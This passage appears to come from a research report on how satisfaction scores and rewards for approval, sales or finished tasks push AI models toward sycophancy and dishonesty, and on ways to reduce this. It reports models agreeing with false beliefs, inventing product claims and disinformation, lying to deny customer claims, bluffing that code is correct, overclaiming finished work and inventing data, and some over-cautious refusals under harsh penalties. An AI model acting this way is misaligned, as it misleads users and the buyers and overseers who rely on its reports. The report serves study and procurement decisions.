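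The warnings' clearest effect was to make people think slightly less of the tool. That would lower its satisfaction score, the measure that matters least to a buyer, but the warnings did not clearly protect people from the tool's advice. If a company piloted two tools and put such a warning on only one, the warning could also bias the comparison against the tool with the more honest label.

### When the rater doesn't pay for the errors

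In most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, participants' decisions affected their own pay or somebody else's, so they had some reason to value good information. Employees often have less reason to value it. If a chatbot tells a sales manager that an impossible delivery date is realistic, he may save an hour of checking and give the tool a top rating, while the warehouse pays for the overtime. Cheng and colleagues' experiments are closer to this case, because the participant enjoyed the advice and the other person in the conflict was less likely to get an apology.

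Professional pride and the risk of blame should make some employees stricter raters than volunteers in an online study. An engineer who signs off a design may value a tool that finds faults in it. The effect of satisfaction scores probably depends on whether the people who give them are accountable for the work.

The person who buys the tool may never use it. A purchasing manager who reads a transcript may judge it more coolly than the user did, because the manager isn't the one being flattered. But a manager who sees only an average satisfaction score, like those from the British government's Copilot trials, loses this advantage. A manager whose own performance depends on how many employees adopt the tool also has a reason not to ask whether it flatters them.

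A survey that asks what new information a tool provided should reward flattery less than one that asks whether staff are satisfied. In one of the studies by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 391 people rated either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot after one conversation. The sycophantic one scored much higher for recognizing their strengths and somewhat higher for giving them clarity about what to do, but the two didn't differ significantly for practical information. More specific questions aren't a complete remedy, because people in the three-week study also found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful.

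### Few experiments with professionals

Nearly all this evidence comes from paid volunteers discussing personal or invented problems. Bo and colleagues' programming task resembles work, but the participants were students. Naveed and Fain also had 198 people write two emails, such as a noise complaint to a property manager, with feedback from one of the four versions. Users of the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the ordinary one, but the final emails were equally good. A buyer would have gained nothing measurable from the objective version on a task this easy, though that might not be true of a contract or a diagnosis.

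Experiments with professionals are scarce, and most address other questions. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a trial in which kidney specialists and obstetricians became significantly more confident in their diagnoses when they used the tool, but not significantly more accurate. This shows that a hospital can't rely on doctors' confidence instead of checking their diagnoses. It doesn't show sycophancy, since the tool also explained its predictions.

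*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot study in which clinicians, most of them nurses, reviewed 21 fictional patients, accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each, and rated their trust in it. This design can show whether clinicians trust correct recommendations more than incorrect ones. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes a larger experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions with one of 13 models or with none. Neither design separates agreement with the user from the other qualities of a recommendation or model.

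A large employer could run the missing experiment during an ordinary pilot. It could randomly assign half its staff a version of the tool instructed to point out errors politely. Experts who don't know which version was used could then grade a sample of the finished work, and the employer could compare those grades with the staff's ratings of the tool. If the candid version produced better work but got lower ratings, the employer would know how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a tool based on satisfaction.

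## Training experiments: what optimizing for approval or sales does to honesty

Users' preference for agreement makes a model less honest only if it affects the model's training and the developer's other objectives don't offset it. Researchers can test part of this by training copies of one model on different rewards and comparing how honest the copies become, which rules out most other explanations for any difference. Most of these experiments reward approval or sales, but a few from 2026 reward completed tasks, which is closer to what many organizations pay for.

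### Raters who choose a convincing mistake

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on which answers people found more helpful. A language model compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer, and no feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

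The researchers then tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They prepared three replies to each of 266 misconceptions: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The agreeing reply scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time, though this may partly reflect a preference for more detailed replies. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts, so an ordinary model would probably fool raters less often.

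Optimizing for the preference model's scores had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more inclined to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat their mistakes about who had written a poem. Sharma and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the preference model picks the one with the highest score. Choosing from up to 32 answers by an older model made it less common for the answer to repeat a user's mistake. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so that training can't be the only cause.

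### How a small tilt in the ratings grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization makes sycophancy worse. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They assume that training raises the score as far as it can while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior. The ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

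where ∝ means "in proportion to" and β is the strength of the optimization. Now take a question in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the original chance that the model agrees with it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(β × score) among agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average among correcting answers. Then

change in the chance of agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If the optimization is weak, this condition holds exactly when agreeing answers score higher on average than the others.

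Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 55% of the time. In the standard preference model, this corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, this same slight preference will make a model that originally agreed with the false belief 30% of the time do so 34% of the time at a β of 1, 54% at 5 and 76% at 10.

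A model that already answers correctly almost every time has some protection, because p(1 − p) is small when p is close to zero. If the model originally agreed only 1% of the time, a β of 5 would raise this to just 2.7%. More accurate models should therefore be less vulnerable on questions of fact. This protection helps less when a manager asks whether his plan is good, since the model may not have strongly favored either answer before training.

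Light training can also hide the problem. For example, raters might choose nine out of ten agreeing answers over a correction 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, an obvious blunder, only 1% of the time. The blunder lowers the average score of agreeing answers below that of corrections, so very weak optimization slightly reduces agreement. With stronger optimization, at a β of 1, the model has mostly learned to avoid the blunder and produces more of the agreeing answers that raters like, so agreement rises from 30% before training to about 37%.

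Shapira and colleagues tested how often real preference models favor agreement. For each of many factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Publicly available preference models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. Since the rest were the majority, the scores pushed the model toward honesty more often than away from it.

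The researchers also suspect that sycophancy grows more when the person who writes a question also rates the answer, because people won't mark down an answer that repeats their own misconception. They didn't test this. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons and staff surveys are worse training signals than ratings from independent judges, since users and staff would be rating answers to their own questions.

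### Instructions to an automated judge

Developers often replace human raters with a language model that grades answers by written instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether such instructions could introduce sycophancy, after finding that people's preference for agreeable answers was weak and often appropriate. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, from 3,602 that AI models express in conversation. They then had a language model write grading instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

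For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that emphasized the value and another with a judge that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to express the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for a copy trained with a neutral judge. The copy trained to express a value agreed inappropriately more often than its opposite for all 20 values, and the average gap grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to about 3 at step 1,000.

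The researchers chose these values because they expected them to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant instructions can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often they do. The result matters for procurement because buyers' criteria often use the same words. A developer could turn a company's request for a "supportive" assistant into grading instructions that reward leaving errors uncorrected, which the company probably doesn't want.

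A larger effect required no training. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and the effect of the user's own profile fell to 3.9 points when a long technical conversation separated it from the question. An application vendor that adds a memory of each employee could therefore make its product more sycophantic than the model it bought. But the profiles described invented people, and real products may store less about their users.

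### Training on simulated sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, rewarding them for success with an audience. The models, which were instructed to be truthful, wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

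OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated the buyers, voters and readers by playing 20 characters with different biographies. Each character read two messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. In rejection fine-tuning, the researchers discarded the less popular message and trained the model to imitate the one that most of the audience chose. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's written thoughts, so it could learn which parts of a message had appealed to them.

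GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged problems. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, although the article had reported at least 78. The table shows the results for text feedback. A model no more persuasive than the untrained version would win 50% of contests.

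| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
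| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Social media posts that encouraged unsafe behavior increased for both models but remained rare.

### How much deception the training added

The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look firmer than it is. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported with it comes from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes is Llama's and the increase in disinformation is Qwen's. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 189% more disinformation, come from a single model trained in one way.

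The 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the rate was the same before and after training. The increase in false social media posts from Qwen is much more convincing, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. But Llama's posts became more accurate under the same training, so competition for readers doesn't always reward false claims.

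El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of biographies. The trained models were again more persuasive. Misrepresentation in sales rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, though in half of them the rise was smaller than the standard deviation between checks. Populism rose clearly in all eight, but a populist statement can be true. With the new audience, election disinformation was unchanged on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

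The researchers also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. This is good evidence that the simulation captured what makes a pitch appealing. But it doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people, since the trained model may also have written better pitches. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the increase in deception came from fine-tuning itself.

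The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so they couldn't compare a claim with the product. A real customer can return a watch case that isn't silicone, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication. The result therefore applies best to claims that customers can't check. The result is directly relevant to companies that choose an AI sales tool by how much it sells, because that criterion would give vendors a reason to train on much the same reward.

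A customer service experiment gave less cause for concern. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested agents on 112 cases such as refunds, insurance claims and debts. Each agent first answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed, so a later false denial couldn't be blamed on ignorance. It then received a business reason to deny the claim, but no instruction to lie. Among 18 existing models, GPT-5.5 never lied in this setting, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases.

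The researchers then used the benchmark to train a few open models. Rewarding the outcome the company preferred did not significantly increase lying, while training aimed at honesty significantly reduced it. Training on successful deception made the lies more effective but no more frequent under the business incentive. The training runs were small and could have missed a moderate increase in lying, but they are still evidence against the idea that rewarding a company's commercial goals always makes a model dishonest.

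### Training a model to sound warm

Users often ask for a friendlier assistant, as they did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether a friendlier style alone affects accuracy. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote the AI's replies to be warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on these replies.

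The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, a relative increase of about 60%. On medical questions it was 8.6 points higher. The average difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to nearly 12 when the user expressed sadness.

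To check whether fine-tuning itself had raised the error rates, the researchers trained two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so they became less honest without an obvious loss of safety. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics also hardly changed, apart from one small model's lower score on general knowledge, so a buyer who compared only those scores would have missed the rise in errors.

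These experiments are strong evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy, but they don't show that it must. The training rewarded only style, whereas a developer can reward correct answers as well. If some of the rewrites softened corrections, the models may also have learned to soften them. Bo and colleagues' chatbot corrected students in a friendly tone, which suggests that a model can be both warm and accurate.

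### Rewards for finishing a task

Many businesses care more about finished work than friendly conversation. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what happens when training rewards claims of success that nobody can check. In one task, a small model reads a program and reports whether it is correct. If it reports a bug, it must supply an input that makes the program fail, which a computer can confirm. If it reports that the program is correct, it gets the reward immediately, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs.

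Let r be the reward for a confirmed bug, b the reward for answering "correct", and p the chance that the model's bug report holds up. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns p·r on average and a bluff always earns b. Honesty should therefore survive roughly when

p·r / b > 1

If a model can prove a bug 70% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a proven bug and 0.8 for answering "correct", the rewards favor bluffing, because trying to prove the bug earns only 0.7 on average. In seven sets of experiments on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, most models trained with a ratio between these two rewards (here 0.7 / 0.8) well below 1 ended up bluffing almost all the time, and no model trained with a ratio above 1 did.

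Checking the work also trained the models to do it better, and once they were good enough, honest attempts earned more reward than bluffs. For comparison, the researchers rewarded some models at random, with the same average reward at the start but no check on their work. In nine matched pairs of runs on logic puzzles with a ratio below 1, all nine randomly rewarded models ended up bluffing. Of the nine models whose work was checked, five bluffed more at first but ended mostly honest, two ended somewhere in between and two collapsed.

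On some of the logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still use the bluffing models' internal activity to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, so the models still encoded the answer but had learned to misreport it.

A company that pays an AI vendor for each "resolved" customer case offers a similar reward. Suppose a real solution and a false claim of success both earn $1, and the agent can solve 70% of hard cases. If the company withholds payment for the false claims it catches, it must catch more than 30% of them for honest attempts to earn more than false claims.

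Buyers can also reward caution too heavily. When the reward for a proven bug was high enough to make the ratio 3, two programming models started reporting bugs in about half of the correct programs. In the mathematics experiment, a model that could solve about 70% of the problems answered "I don't know" to almost all of them when the penalty for a mistake was about nine times the reward for a correct answer, but kept answering when the penalty was about three times the reward. Kalai and colleagues' formula gives penalties close to these for confidence thresholds of 90% and 75%, respectively. A penalty that works well in a buyer's test may therefore be too harsh for training a weak model.

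Evidence from more realistic tasks is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of training. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often left work unfinished and gave misleading reports about it. Training that rewards the appearance of completion may be a cause, but the study didn't test this. It notes that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that the rate of invented citations changed between stages of training, but its design couldn't show which reward was responsible.

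Pressure to finish a task can have a similar effect without any training. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gave AI research agents tasks with missing data, and some agents had instructions that discouraged them from stopping or reporting failure. Removing these instructions cut the share of cases in which agents invented data without admitting it from 20.6% to 3.2%. The agents still invented data almost as often, but they admitted it far more often. An office that tells its AI tool never to give up may therefore be causing some of the tool's dishonesty.

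Research on cost is even scarcer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a method that rewards small models for reasoning faithfully. During training, the models used 204 to 337 tokens per answer, compared with 1,027 to 1,805 under a standard method. Shorter answers are cheaper to produce, so low cost and honesty needn't conflict. But the result doesn't show how rewarding short answers directly would affect honesty. A model trained that way might leave out its doubts to save words.

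### Ways to reduce the trade-off

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions to the rater. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, then had the Claude 2 preference model score the replies as usual. When they used these scores to choose among answers from a model told to be sycophantic, the chosen answers were more truthful than those chosen with the ordinary scores, but still much less truthful than those chosen by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the ordinary preference model's choices were sycophantic, compared with 25% for the ideal judge, which chose a sycophantic answer only when none of the 4,096 candidates was truthful. The comparison measured only truthfulness, so it doesn't show whether the answers became less helpful in other ways.

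Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = ln(m₁/m₀) / β

or zero if this is negative. In the earlier example, where raters chose agreement 55% of the time, λ is about 0.2 points and the model goes on agreeing 30% of the time however strong the optimization. The researchers prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, so it should preserve most of what the model learned from the ratings. They didn't train a model this way, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

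The penalty keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level but doesn't reduce it below that level. It also depends on a detector that can recognize agreement and on knowing which beliefs are false. It is feasible to check a belief about tax rates but hard to check a manager's opinion of his own strategy. A model might also learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by leaving out an objection.

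Personal advice rarely has a single correct answer, so Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, train models on replies that everyone affected could accept. If a researcher asks whether to let AI write her conference reviews, the model might identify the authors whose papers she is reviewing, the conference official in charge and her partner as people affected. It writes ten replies, judges each from every affected person's viewpoint, including the user's, and discards any that one of them would veto. Training then makes the model more likely to give the remaining replies.

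This training reduced the share of replies that sided with the user from 75% to 34% in conflicts where members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. When the two people in a conflict each told their side, the model cleared both 27% of the time, down from 63%. Among replies that clearly took a side on a user's harmful plan, the share endorsing it fell from 34% to 3%. The main model tested took a side in 16% of its replies to such plans before training and 86% afterward, so much of the change was from vague answers to open criticism.

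The method made the model more likely to blame users whom the forum had cleared. It also takes a lot of computing, because the model has to play several people for every question. However, the training data from an 8-billion-parameter model also worked on a model four times as large. The trained models followed instructions as well as before. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured the results with automated judges rather than users' ratings, and the user experiments suggest that many people would like the more critical replies less.

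A company could use the same idea with real people. When a sales manager asks an AI tool whether a delivery date is realistic, the warehouse staff who must meet that date could also rate the answer. They have less reason to reward flattery of the manager, though they may reward excessive caution.

The timing of rewards can also help keep a model honest. On their harder logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded a model only for answers it could prove, then later rewarded unproven claims too. Under the later reward, the original model would have earned more by bluffing, but the first stage had improved the model enough that honest attempts still earned more. It stayed at least 67% honest after the change, while models trained on the later reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. A developer that wanted to use customers' ratings might train for verified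 accuracy first, but nobody has shown that this works with human approval.

### From a laboratory reward to a buyer's score

All of these experiments train models on substitutes for scores from real purchases, such as the choices of imaginary shoppers or a judge's opinion of how supportive an answer is. Most also use one reward at a time, whereas a developer combines many. Tests of accuracy might cancel the effect of a small reward for approval, or the two might interact badly, as OpenAI believes several changes did in its April 2025 update.

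Most of the models are also small or old. The experiments on sales, automated judges and bluffing used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-4o, the largest in the warmth experiment, dates from 2024. A stronger model knows more, which should reduce the effects on factual questions. But it may also be better at writing wrong answers that raters find convincing, so it's unclear from size alone whether the effects would be larger or smaller.

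Researchers could test this more directly by training one copy of an AI note-taking tool on doctors' satisfaction, another on how little time doctors spend editing the notes, and a third on accuracy as judged by independent clinicians. They could count the invented findings and missing symptoms in each copy's notes from new appointments. Training on editing time would probably reduce only the errors that doctors notice. A copy trained on Ontario's full scoring table would probably change little, because most of the points were for things that training can't affect, such as a local office.
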